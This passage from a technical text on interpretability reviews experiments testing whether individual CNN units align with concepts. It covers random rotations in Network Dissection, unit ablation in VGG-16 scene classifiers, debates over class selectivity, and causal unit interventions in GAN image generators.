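Bau and colleagues ran the comparison on the 256 conv5 units of the AlexNet trained on Places205. They filled a 256 by 256 matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution, then adjusted its columns one after another so that each had length 1 and was at right angles to the others. The resulting matrix Q is equally likely to be any rotation of the space. They replaced the activations h with Qh at every image position and dissected the 256 rotated units as if they were neurons. Each rotated unit is a weighted sum of all 256 original units. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size.

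The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If concepts lay along most directions, the rotation would have changed which concepts the units detected but not how many.

Network Dissection also tested partial rotations, written Q^α, with α between 0 and 1. Any rotation of a 256-dimensional space is made up of rotations in 128 separate planes, each with its own angle, and Q^α rotates each plane by the fraction α of its angle. With α = 0 nothing changes, and α = 1 gives the full rotation Q. The number of unique detectors fell as α grew, so the axes became less interpretable as they moved further from the original neurons.

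The result from one rotation of one network could be a fluke, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets. One was trained on Places365, a similar collection with 365 kinds of scene, and the other on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. Both networks lost many of their detectors. The Places365 network lost more, but it also started with more.

These results need not contradict those of Szegedy and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. Zhou and colleagues show the best detectors of several concepts before and after rotation. For most of these concepts, the rotated detector had both a worse score and worse top images. For heads, the images that most strongly activated the rotated unit looked highly consistent, and only the score over the whole collection showed that it matched the concept less well. Broden has more than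 59,000 images, so a handful of top images is a tiny sample of the positions where a unit is strongly active. A unit that responds most strongly to heads, and slightly less strongly to many other things, would look like a head detector if we saw only its top images.

### Why the classifier doesn't suffer

The rotation removes most of the detectors but loses no information. Bau and colleagues point out that a network that reverses the rotation before its next step gives exactly the same outputs. Two layers can therefore be equally useful for classification but differ greatly in how many of their units match concepts.

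This argument relies on adding the reverse rotation by hand. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training could compensate for the rotation. They kept AlexNet's layers fixed up to pool5, a step after conv5 that takes the largest activation of each unit in each small neighbourhood. They rotated the pool5 activations at random, reset the next three layers, and retrained them on Places365. The original network's accuracy was 50.3%. Retraining raised it to 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without.

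The later layers could adapt because the rotation came after the ReLU and the pooling, and the next operation was a weighted sum. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that retraining the later layers could not reverse a rotation placed before the nonlinearity. In these tests, which used small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell about as much as if the early layers had kept their random weights. This can happen because a rotation before ReLU can give two different photographs the same activations, as in the earlier example of a dog and grass.

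So AlexNet's later layers can use any rotation of the finished activations, but the network could not have computed those activations with arbitrarily rotated neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) suggests that a privileged basis can also make activations cluster around the neurons' axes during training, which could explain the alignment. The rotation experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because every AlexNet in it had the same kind of nonlinearity.

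### Orthogonality is not enough

A rotation preserves angles, so any concept directions that are orthogonal in conv5 are still orthogonal after Q. Yet four-fifths of the unique detectors disappear. Orthogonality alone therefore can't explain why AlexNet has interpretable units. Its neurons must also line up with concepts in some way, much more than randomly chosen axes would.

However, the test doesn't show that AlexNet's concept directions are orthogonal, or even that they lie on the neurons' axes. Network dissection measures how well a neuron detects a concept, which is a different property. In the earlier example of the tilted snow direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), the third neuron responds only to snow, so dissection could give it a perfect score. But the snow direction is about 37 degrees from that neuron's axis, because snow also activates the first neuron.

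Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) measured angles between concept classifiers directly in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*. Using Broden's labels, they trained 660 linear classifiers to recognise objects and parts from the last convolutional layers of two networks, ResNet18 and VGG16. The average angle between two classifiers' weight vectors was 85.7 degrees in ResNet18 and 88.2 in VGG16, which they treat as approximately orthogonal. But each layer has only 512 units, so 660 directions can't all be orthogonal. Random directions in 512 dimensions are 90 degrees apart on average, with a typical deviation of about 2.5 degrees, so the classifiers are slightly less orthogonal than random vectors. The closest pair in ResNet18 is only 45.5 degrees apart. The angles between classifiers can also differ from the angles between the concept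 directions themselves.

If training favours the neurons' axes, one might expect different networks to end up with similar neurons. To measure this, Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, paired the neurons of one network with those of another so that paired neurons respond as similarly as possible to the same inputs. Unlike many common measures of similarity, theirs generally changes when one network's activations are rotated. They found that the responses of individual units matched better than chance in deep layers. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* used a stricter comparison, but found that for all but the narrowest networks, the neurons of two trained networks matched less well than those of two networks with random weights. A network can therefore depend on its own neurons' axes even if the neurons of another network trained on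 the same task respond differently.

### Whether other axes would score higher

A random rotation is a weak baseline because, with 256 neurons, it has practically no chance of coming close to any particular alignment. The test shows that AlexNet's neurons are much more interpretable than typical axes, but not that they are the most interpretable axes available, since a carefully chosen rotation might do better.

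Doumanoglou and colleagues looked for such a rotation without using any concept labels. They reasoned that if each axis detects one concept, only a few axes should be active at any image position, since a patch that shows a car doesn't also show a plane or the sky. They started from the neurons' axes and adjusted them, keeping them at right angles to each other, so that each position strongly activated at least one axis but as few as possible. They also penalised axes that were hardly ever active. In both networks where they left out this penalty, the learned axes had a much lower total score than the neurons.

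They then labelled the learned axes by IoU on Broden and compared them with the original neurons on images held back from training. In the last convolutional layers of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet18, the learned axes had a higher total score and matched more different concepts than the neurons. They averaged the counts over all possible cut-offs, so these results don't depend on the 0.04 cut-off. In VGG16, the learned axes had a higher total score but matched about as many different concepts as the neurons.

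The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Doumanoglou and colleagues used the usual 0.5% threshold for the neurons but learned the thresholds for the new axes. As the arithmetic above shows, a fixed 0.5% region limits the score for any concept that covers a much larger area, so some of the improvement may come from the thresholds rather than the rotation. Scoring the original neurons with learned thresholds would separate the two effects.

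Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, dropped the requirement that the directions be orthogonal. They grouped the activations of an early ResNet50 layer with 256 neurons into 256 clusters and used these to define new directions. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were, using an automatic measure that agreed fairly well with human judgements for early layers. The new directions scored higher than the neurons. This score has the same weakness as the evidence from Szegedy and colleagues, because a unit's top five images are little guide to the rest of its activity. Still, comparing neurons with carefully chosen directions is a harder test for the neurons than comparing them with a random rotation.

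Both studies suggest that the neurons' axes are good but not optimal. A network may only partly align its neurons with concepts, or it may represent some concepts with single neurons and others with combinations of neurons.

### What changes the number of detectors

If alignment with neurons comes from training, changes in training should affect it. Bau and colleagues trained several variants of the Places205 AlexNet and dissected conv5 in each. Three training runs from different random starting weights produced similar numbers of detectors. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps used for the standard network.

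**Dropout** sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. When AlexNet was trained without dropout in its fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones, conv5 had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Bau and colleagues don't explain why.

Batch normalisation considerably reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it "whitens" each layer, making it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training, with an effect similar to that of the random rotation. They present this as an intuition, and there are reasons to doubt it. Unlike true whitening, standard batch normalisation leaves the neurons correlated, and ReLU still acts on each neuron afterwards. ResNets also use batch normalisation throughout, yet they had the most unique detectors of all the architectures in the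 study, so even if it weakens alignment in AlexNet, it doesn't prevent a network from having many detectors.

Depth seemed to increase the number of unique detectors. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Within a single network, colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers, while later layers had more object and part detectors. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to convolutional networks building complex patterns out of simpler ones, which gives later layers more capacity to represent objects. But the architectures also differ in layer size, and larger layers have more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first.

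Widening conv5 had a clearer effect, up to a point. Bau and colleagues tripled the layer from 256 to 768 units, removed the fully connected layers, and computed the class scores from each unit's average activation. Trained on Places365, this network was only about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, and its conv5 had many more unique detectors. Expanding conv5 further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, added few new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may not be able to separate any more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it classify scenes. The initial gain in detectors is hard to attribute to width alone, because the layers after conv5 also changed.

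The number and kind of detectors also depended on the training task. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than those trained to recognise objects, perhaps because scenes contain many objects and detecting them helps. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One network, trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, never received colour as an input and had almost no colour detectors.

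## Object detectors in a scene classifier

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that convolutional networks trained only to classify scenes develop object detectors, even though a label such as "bedroom" doesn't show which pixels contain the bed. They reasoned that scenes consist of objects, so detecting objects helps to recognise scenes. Network dissection later gave researchers a way to score such detectors, but a good score doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested whether a network called VGG-16 uses such units by switching them off.

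VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, named conv1_1 to conv5_3, followed by three fully connected layers. This copy was trained on Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. It classifies 53.3% of new photographs correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. Most of the experiments concern conv5_3, which has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 grid of activations.

### Labels from a segmentation model

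The 2017 experiments relied on Broden's human labels. In 2020 Bau and colleagues instead used a segmentation model, a second network that predicts which concepts each pixel shows. It can label any photograph, so they could dissect VGG-16 on Places365 images held back from training. They scored every unit against 1,825 concepts and marked the top 1% of each unit's activations rather than the top 0.5%.

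The concept list is less varied than its length suggests. The segmentation model covers 335 object classes, 25 materials, 11 colours and 1,452 object parts, but 1,340 of those parts are just the top, bottom, left and right halves of the 335 object classes. Bau and colleagues created them by dividing the box around each object.

The segmentation model also makes many mistakes. Its average IoU against human labels is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If the predicted and true regions are the same size, an IoU of 23.4% means that each covers about 38% of the other. A unit that located an object perfectly could therefore get a low score because the segmentation model's labels were wrong. The errors could also raise a unit's score if the unit and the segmentation model confuse the same things.

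The new threshold makes the 0.04 cut-off easier to pass. A random 1% of the pixels has an expected IoU of at most about 0.01 with any one concept, twice as much as a random 0.5%. The cut-off is therefore about four times this chance level, rather than eight. Each unit also now has 1,825 concepts it could match.

With this cut-off, the units of conv5_3 matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units often matched the same concept, as with "airplane" and "head". Most object detectors appeared in the last few layers. Two layers earlier, conv5_1 matched fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25).

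In conv5_3, 93 concepts have at least one matching unit, but 284 of the 335 object classes have none. The network may still represent a class without a matching unit as a direction across several units in the layer, or it may not represent the class at all. Dissection looks at one unit at a time, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

### The airplane unit

Unit 150 of conv5_3 matches "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. Places365 has no airplane label, though five of its scene classes involve aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Photographs in these classes don't always contain an airplane.

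An IoU of 9.0% leaves room for a lot of other activity. The unit's marked region covers 1% of all pixels by definition. Let a be the share of pixels that the segmentation model labels as airplane, and x the share that lies in both regions. Then

x / (0.01 + a - x) = 0.09, and therefore x = 0.0826 × (0.01 + a).

The five aviation classes make up only 1.4% of the test photographs, so airplanes almost certainly cover less than 1% of the pixels. If a is below 0.01, x is below about 0.00165, or about a sixth of the marked region. At least five-sixths of the places where unit 150 is most active therefore lie outside any labelled airplane. Some of these places may be airplanes that the segmentation model missed, or pixels just beyond an airplane's edge, since each activation covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. They may also include many other things.

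Bau and colleagues tested the unit on a second collection, ImageNet, whose photographs each focus on one main object. Two of its 1,000 classes are airplanes, "airliner" and "warplane". The researchers classified a photograph as an airplane if the unit's highest activation anywhere in it exceeded 23.4. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%, although the unit had never received an airplane label. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes that the test accepts and the share of other photographs that it rejects, so a coin toss scores 50%.

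Suppose, however, that we see only that the unit's activation has passed the threshold. How likely is it that the photograph shows an airplane? Call such an activation an alarm. Bau and colleagues report only the average of the two rates, so assume that they are equal. The unit then gives an alarm for 85.6% of airplanes and for 14.4% of other photographs. If every ImageNet class is equally common, 0.2% of photographs show airplanes. Bayes' rule, which combines these rates with how common airplanes are, gives

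P(airplane, given an alarm) = (0.856 × 0.002) / (0.856 × 0.002 + 0.144 × 0.998) ≈ 0.012.

In a set with one photograph from each of the 1,000 classes, the two airplane photographs produce 1.7 alarms on average, and the other 998 produce about 144. Only about 1.2% of the alarms come from airplane photographs.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal rates. If the unit accepted only 75% of airplanes with the same balanced accuracy, it would accept 3.8% of other photographs, and airplanes would make up 3.8% of all the photographs it accepted. For airplanes to make up most of them, the unit would have to accept fewer than about one in 700 of the other photographs. Some false alarms might be photographs with an airplane in the background, because ImageNet labels only the main object. Still, under most plausible divisions of the errors, airplanes would be a small minority of the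 accepted photographs.

The unit is still informative about airplanes. An alarm raises the probability of an airplane about sixfold, from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.03%. A later layer can combine this evidence with that from other units. But the unit is far too inaccurate to be a single-neuron code for airplanes, since with equal error rates it would give about 84 false alarms for every airplane it detected.

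Whether unit 150 counts as an "object detector" therefore depends on the standard used. Researchers who scored single units in image classifiers by hits and false alarms found many misses and false alarms for object classes, and concluded that hidden layers contain no object detectors. That conclusion follows if a detector has to be reliable by itself, but a unit can fail this standard and still matter to the network.

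### Switching units off

To measure how much a unit matters, Bau and colleagues set its output to zero at every image position, without retraining the network. They then measured how well the network distinguished one scene class from all the others. The test is again balanced, with a chance level of 50%, so a network that never classified anything as a ski resort would score 50% for that class.

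Their main example is "ski resort". They ranked all 512 units of conv5_3 by how much removing each one alone hurt the network's recognition of ski resorts. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the units on training photographs and made the measurements below on new ones, so quirks of the test set couldn't affect which units they selected.

| Units left in conv5_3 | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
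|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported in the main text |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The same pattern held across the 365 classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. Recognising any one kind of scene therefore depends mostly on about 4% of the layer's units.

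The network with 20 units could be a poor ski-resort classifier in practice, despite its balanced accuracy of 77.7%. Its overall accuracy is 2.1%, so it puts most photographs in the wrong class. It could mislabel up to 45% of other scenes as ski resorts and still reach 77.7%, as long as it recognised nearly every ski resort. The 20 units do carry enough information to separate ski resorts from most other scenes.

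The units that matter for ski resorts also help the network recognise other scenes. Removing the 20 most important ones lowers overall accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so even if the network stopped recognising them altogether, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 points. The rest of the loss must come from other classes, presumably scenes with similar contents.

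The same conclusion holds for the whole layer. Each class has a list of its 20 most important units, so 512 units fill 7,300 places, and the average unit is on the lists of about 14 classes. As with Thorpe's coloured shapes, the kind of code depends on the concept. The units form a distributed code for scenes, but come closer to a single-neuron code for objects such as snow and trees.

Bau and colleagues also compared each unit's IoU with the number of classes for which it was among the four most important units. Units important to many classes tended to match a concept well, while units important to one class or none had lower scores. A plausible explanation is that a snow detector helps with every snowy scene, whereas a unit that serves a single class can respond to a combination of features that isn't on the concept list. This is only a correlation, though, and a unit with strong outgoing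 connections might matter to many classes regardless of how well it matches a concept.

### Do selective units matter?

The measurements for individual classes answer an earlier challenge. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most selectively are also the ones a network needs most. They measured selectivity for the classes that the network learns to recognise. If μ_max is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average over all other classes, then

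selectivity = (μ_max - μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 - 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit equally active for every class scores 0, and a unit active for only one class scores 1.

When there are many classes, a unit can score close to 1 even if it responds to several of them. For example, a unit might be equally active for 10 of 365 classes and inactive for the rest. Taking one of these 10 as its top class, its average activity over the other 364 is 9/364 of its peak, or about 0.025, so it scores 0.95. A high score therefore shows that a unit responds to few classes, but a single-neuron code requires it to respond to only one.

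Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared how much performance fell with each unit's selectivity index. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the digit network, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was -0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative relation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relation. In the ImageNet network, the researchers found no sign that selective units mattered more. The results were similar when they replaced the index with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

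Other experiments in the same paper gave Morcos and colleagues a reason to think that networks that generalise well avoid depending on single units. As units were removed, networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that did best on new photographs also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to removals and their units less selective. This fits the 2017 experiments, in which AlexNet had fewer detectors when it used batch normalisation. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying them may mislead researchers about how it works.

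Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They confirmed that removing any one unit from AlexNet barely changes it. But removing a unit that responded to beds, in the last convolutional layer of a Places365 network, lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms, while overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so overall accuracy can barely change even when a few classes are severely damaged.

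For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 drops would look substantial even if removing a unit only changed some answers at random, because each Places365 class had 200 test photographs and a handful of changed answers moves its accuracy by several points. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and removed the rotated directions one at a time. In both AlexNet and a ResNet18, the largest drop for any class was generally smaller for these random directions than for units. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the neurons' own axes are special in this respect.

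Zhou and colleagues also found that selectivity does predict importance if importance means the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. Removing more selective units caused larger drops for the worst-affected class but smaller drops in overall accuracy, so both sides' measurements can be right. In another test, they used the concepts that a unit matched to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. The predictions were right for 38.7% of the units in two AlexNets not used to fit the predictor, compared with about 0.3% for a uniform guess among 365 classes.

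They then removed several units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. Bau and colleagues later found a similar result in VGG-16 with a different procedure. They ranked the units once, by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone, and then removed the top 20 together. If two units do the same job, removing either one alone may have little effect, so this ranking can miss both. Removing units in sequence can identify the second unit after the first is gone.

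*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none. A general claim about what a network's units do is therefore likely to be wrong about many of them.

The disagreement also partly reflects the difference between classes and concepts. The bed unit helps the network recognise bedrooms, youth hostels and other scenes with beds, so a measure of selectivity for a single class understates how specific the unit is. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't measured selectivity for features and that their conclusion might not extend to it. In VGG-16, the units that matched concepts best tended to be important to many classes, which suggests that the distinction matters.

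### Training networks to be less selective

A trained network that relies on selective units might have learned to do its task without them if it had been trained differently. Removing units can't test this, because the rest of the network was trained with those units present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added a term to the training loss that either penalizes or rewards class selectivity, averaged over the units of every layer except the output layer. A coefficient α sets the term's strength, and a negative α penalizes selectivity.

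A mild penalty on selectivity (α = -1) raised the accuracy of ResNet18, trained on a small version of ImageNet called Tiny ImageNet, from 51.6% to 53.6% and lowered its average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22. At α = -3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. A version of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 lost half a percentage point when selectivity fell by a factor of five.

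Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest reward that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. The results were similar when they applied the selectivity term in the loss only to the last three layers, which suggests that the drop wasn't simply due to early layers being unable to recognise whole objects. Concept whitening gave a few concepts their own axes with almost no loss of accuracy. The two results are compatible because concept whitening aligned chosen objects in a single layer, whereas the selectivity term pushes every unit towards some class.

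A network penalized for class selectivity could lower the penalty just by rotating its selective directions away from the neurons' axes. Each unit would then look unselective, while a combination of units stayed as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. First, they compared the layers of penalized and ordinary networks with a similarity measure that ignores rotation and other invertible linear changes. Penalized networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the two kinds of network don't simply hold rotated versions of the same activations. Second, they searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that most of the lost selectivity had not moved to other directions.

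The last two convolutional layers were an exception: their best combinations of units kept about the same selectivity however strong the penalty was. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this is because these layers are close to the output, where the network must separate the classes. This exception may matter more for the question of orthogonal concepts than the main result, because highly selective directions remained available even though training discouraged individual units from being selective. The measurements don't establish that these directions are orthogonal, but they show that class information near the output doesn't need to lie on the neurons' axes.

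*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from these experiments that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That seems too strong as a general conclusion. The experiments show that a network can do without much selectivity, but normally trained networks do develop selective units, and removing those units impairs recognition of particular classes. A differently trained network could recognise bedrooms another way, but that matters little for explaining how one of these networks does it. Leavitt and Morcos also tested only image classifiers and measured only selectivity for classes, so their results provide little evidence about units that detect snow or beds.

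*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity matters most for learning during the first epochs, or passes through the training data. This could reconcile some of the earlier results, because a network might need selective units early on and depend on them less by the end. It also makes removing units from a trained network a weaker test of their importance, because a unit whose removal has little effect after training may have helped the network learn.

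Other training choices can also spread information across units. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with 50% dropout in its last convolutional layer. Removing any one unit from that layer then did much less damage. Dropout also sharply reduced the number of interpretable units and lowered overall accuracy by 2 percentage points. Single units in the layer below became more important to particular classes, perhaps compensating for the change. Dropout makes individual units unreliable during training, which favors storing each concept in several units. So the small sets of units in VGG-16 partly reflect its training, not only the requirements of scene classification.

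### What a fair comparison would involve

Removing units shows that small sets of them matter to VGG-16, which matching scores alone can't show. The relevant concepts still might not lie along the neurons' axes.

In the two-neuron code from earlier, the dog direction was (0.8, 0.6) and the grass direction (-0.6, 0.8). Switching off the first neuron leaves (0, 0.6 f_1 + 0.8 f_2). The dog reading changes from f_1 to 0.36 f_1 + 0.48 f_2, and the grass reading from f_2 to 0.48 f_1 + 0.64 f_2. The neuron therefore matters to both concepts, although neither lies on its axis. Subtracting (w_1·h) w_1 from h removes the dog direction itself, which sets the dog reading to zero and leaves the grass reading unchanged, so in a code like this, removing a well-chosen direction is more selective than switching off any neuron.

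Suppose the network recognised ski resorts along one randomly oriented direction in the 512-dimensional space. The 20 largest of that direction's 512 entries would hold about 24% of its squared length, so removing those 20 units would leave about three-quarters of the signal along it. VGG-16's accuracy instead falls almost to chance, which suggests a more concentrated code. Zhou and colleagues similarly found larger drops from removing units than from removing random directions. The random direction is only a partial baseline, because accuracy need not fall in proportion to the signal, and the network may use many directions for ski resorts.

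A stricter test would search for the 20 orthogonal directions whose removal most impairs recognition of "ski resort", without requiring them to be neurons. These directions would do at least as much damage as the 20 units, since the search could choose the units themselves, so the test is how much more damage they do. If two or three well-chosen directions did as much damage as all 20 units, the units would mostly be carrying pieces of a pattern. If the best directions lay close to individual units, the case for alignment with neurons would be much stronger. Bau and colleagues report no comparison with equally well-chosen rotated directions in their main text, and Zhou and colleagues used random rotated directions in their comparison.

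## Tree and door units in an image generator

An image generator computes its activations first and then produces the image from them, so an active tree unit may help to cause a tree to appear. In VGG-16, by contrast, a unit responds to an airplane that is already in the photograph. In the second half of their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues dissected image generators, then switched units on and off to see which objects appeared or vanished.

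They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The photographs have no labels identifying trees or even the type of scene.

The generators were Progressive GANs, which turn 512 random numbers into a 256-by-256-pixel image through 15 convolutional layers. One was trained on 2.21 million photographs of kitchens and another on 1.26 million of churches. Each layer works only from the activations of the layer before, so every layer must contain the information about every object in the final image. In *GAN Dissection*, the forerunner of the 2020 paper, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore asked how a layer encodes an object rather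 than whether it does.

### Units that match objects

Bau and colleagues scored the units by IoU, as they had for VGG-16, but compared each unit with the objects in the generated image. In the kitchen generator, layer5 matched the most objects and parts. Of its 512 units, 67 scored above the 0.04 cut-off, including 19 for objects, 41 for parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours. Several units matched "oven" and several matched "chair". A unit could match ovens of quite different styles, so it wasn't tied to one pattern of pixels.

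VGG-16 had most of its object detectors in its last layers, whereas the generators had theirs in their middle layers. In a living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found almost no matching units in the first layer's output, many object units in layers 4 to 7, and mostly materials, edges and colours from layer 10 onwards.

*GAN Dissection* also shows that many units can match the same object. In one layer of a dining-room generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in a layer of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas. The example table unit had an IoU of 0.34 and VGG-16's airplane unit had 0.09, but the scores aren't comparable. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues chose the most informative threshold for each unit and concept, so the marked region could grow to the size of a table.

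People also described all 512 units in layer4 of the living-room generator, based on the images that activated each unit most. At least half of the descriptions agreed on a word for only 201 units. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. The other five were rejected because people had seen only the top 20 images for each unit, while dissection calculated its labels over 1,000 images. One unit was mostly active on sofas in its top images but on ceilings in the larger sample.

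### A window unit that windows can do without

Unit 314 in layer5 of the kitchen generator matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues tested whether its activation predicts a large window (one covering more than 5% of the image). They used 800 generated images with a large window and 800 without. Predicting a large window whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 8.03 was 78.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

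If misses and false alarms were equally common, unit 314 would stay below the threshold in about 174 of the 800 images with a large window. Bau and colleagues show examples of such images and say that they are common. In a classifier, a miss like this would only mean that the unit had not responded to something in the photograph. In a generator, the window must come from the layer's activations, so when unit 314 is inactive, other units must be producing it. The generator therefore doesn't need unit 314 to draw a window, even though the unit is a fairly good sign of one.

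Some of the false alarms may be less serious than they look, because an image without a large window can still contain a small one. Bau and colleagues had to change the activations to find out whether units cause objects to appear.

### Removing tree units

Researchers ranked the 512 units in layer4 of the church generator by how well each matched "tree", then set the top 20 to zero. Across 10,000 random images, zeroing these units removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. Buildings and other objects stayed the same, and the images looked about as realistic as before. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, walls and windows now appeared.

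Removing the tree units left the buildings unchanged. If those units had carried a large part of the building signal, the buildings should have been damaged too, just as switching off either neuron in the two-neuron code for dogs and grass disturbs both concepts. The result resembles an arrangement in which each concept has its own group of neurons, although it doesn't show that the groups are completely separate.

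Bau and colleagues take the uncovered walls as a sign that the generator had computed details it didn't need for the final image. If so, different units in layer4 can represent a tree and the building behind it at the same position. But layer4 has only an 8 by 8 grid, so each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Later layers combine neighbouring positions, so they could instead have filled the gap with a plausible wall based on the visible parts of the building. The removal experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

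Nearly half of the tree pixels survived, so the 20 units aren't the complete tree code. They may not even be the 20 that matter most, because Bau and colleagues chose them by how well they matched trees and not by their effect. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had searched for effective sets directly, using a measure they call the average causal effect:

effect = (average amount of the object with the units forced on) - (average amount with the units forced off).

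They divided the amounts by the object's usual share of the image so that rare and common objects could be compared. They worked with sets of units because they had found that objects tend to depend on more than one. Trying every set of 20 units out of 512 would mean testing more than 10^35 sets, so they instead gave each unit a number α between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. Forcing a unit off multiplies its activation by 1 - α, and forcing it on moves its activation the fraction α of the way towards a high value typical of the object. They adjusted all 512 numbers together to increase the effect, with a penalty on large values, and kept the units with the highest α.

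In a conference-room generator, removing 20 units chosen in this way erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which set of units was removed. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room always has chairs and a bedroom always has a window. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On the Units of GANs*, a summary of the work, that "not every object has a simple causal encoding".

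The limit of 20 units could also explain part of this difference. If 65 units match sofas, removing 20 leaves 45. An object that appears in every training photograph may have more units, in which case removing a larger set would erase it. Comparing objects after removing the same number of units doesn't show whether an object remains because it has many units or because later layers restore it.

Removing 20 random units doesn't change the images much. When Bau and colleagues did this to one generator as a control, raters preferred the changed images 49.9% of the time, and an automatic measure of realism changed by no more than 0.01. When they instead removed 20 units chosen for being most active in images with visible flaws, raters preferred the changed images 72.4% of the time.

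### Adding doors

For the opposite test, Bau and colleagues took the 20 units in layer4 of the church generator that best matched "door" and forced them to a high activation at one position at a time, covering every position in 10,000 images. They then counted the new door pixels. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or the sky.

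The same 20 activations also produced different doors, each with a size, style and position that suited its building. The units therefore don't specify a particular door, and the rest of the activations must supply the details.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had measured how much forcing the door units on changed each later layer, relative to that layer's normal activity, to find where the door disappeared. The change grew through the layers and peaked at layer 12. At the last layer they mapped, the change was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They concluded that later layers can "veto" a door that doesn't fit, but did not explain how.

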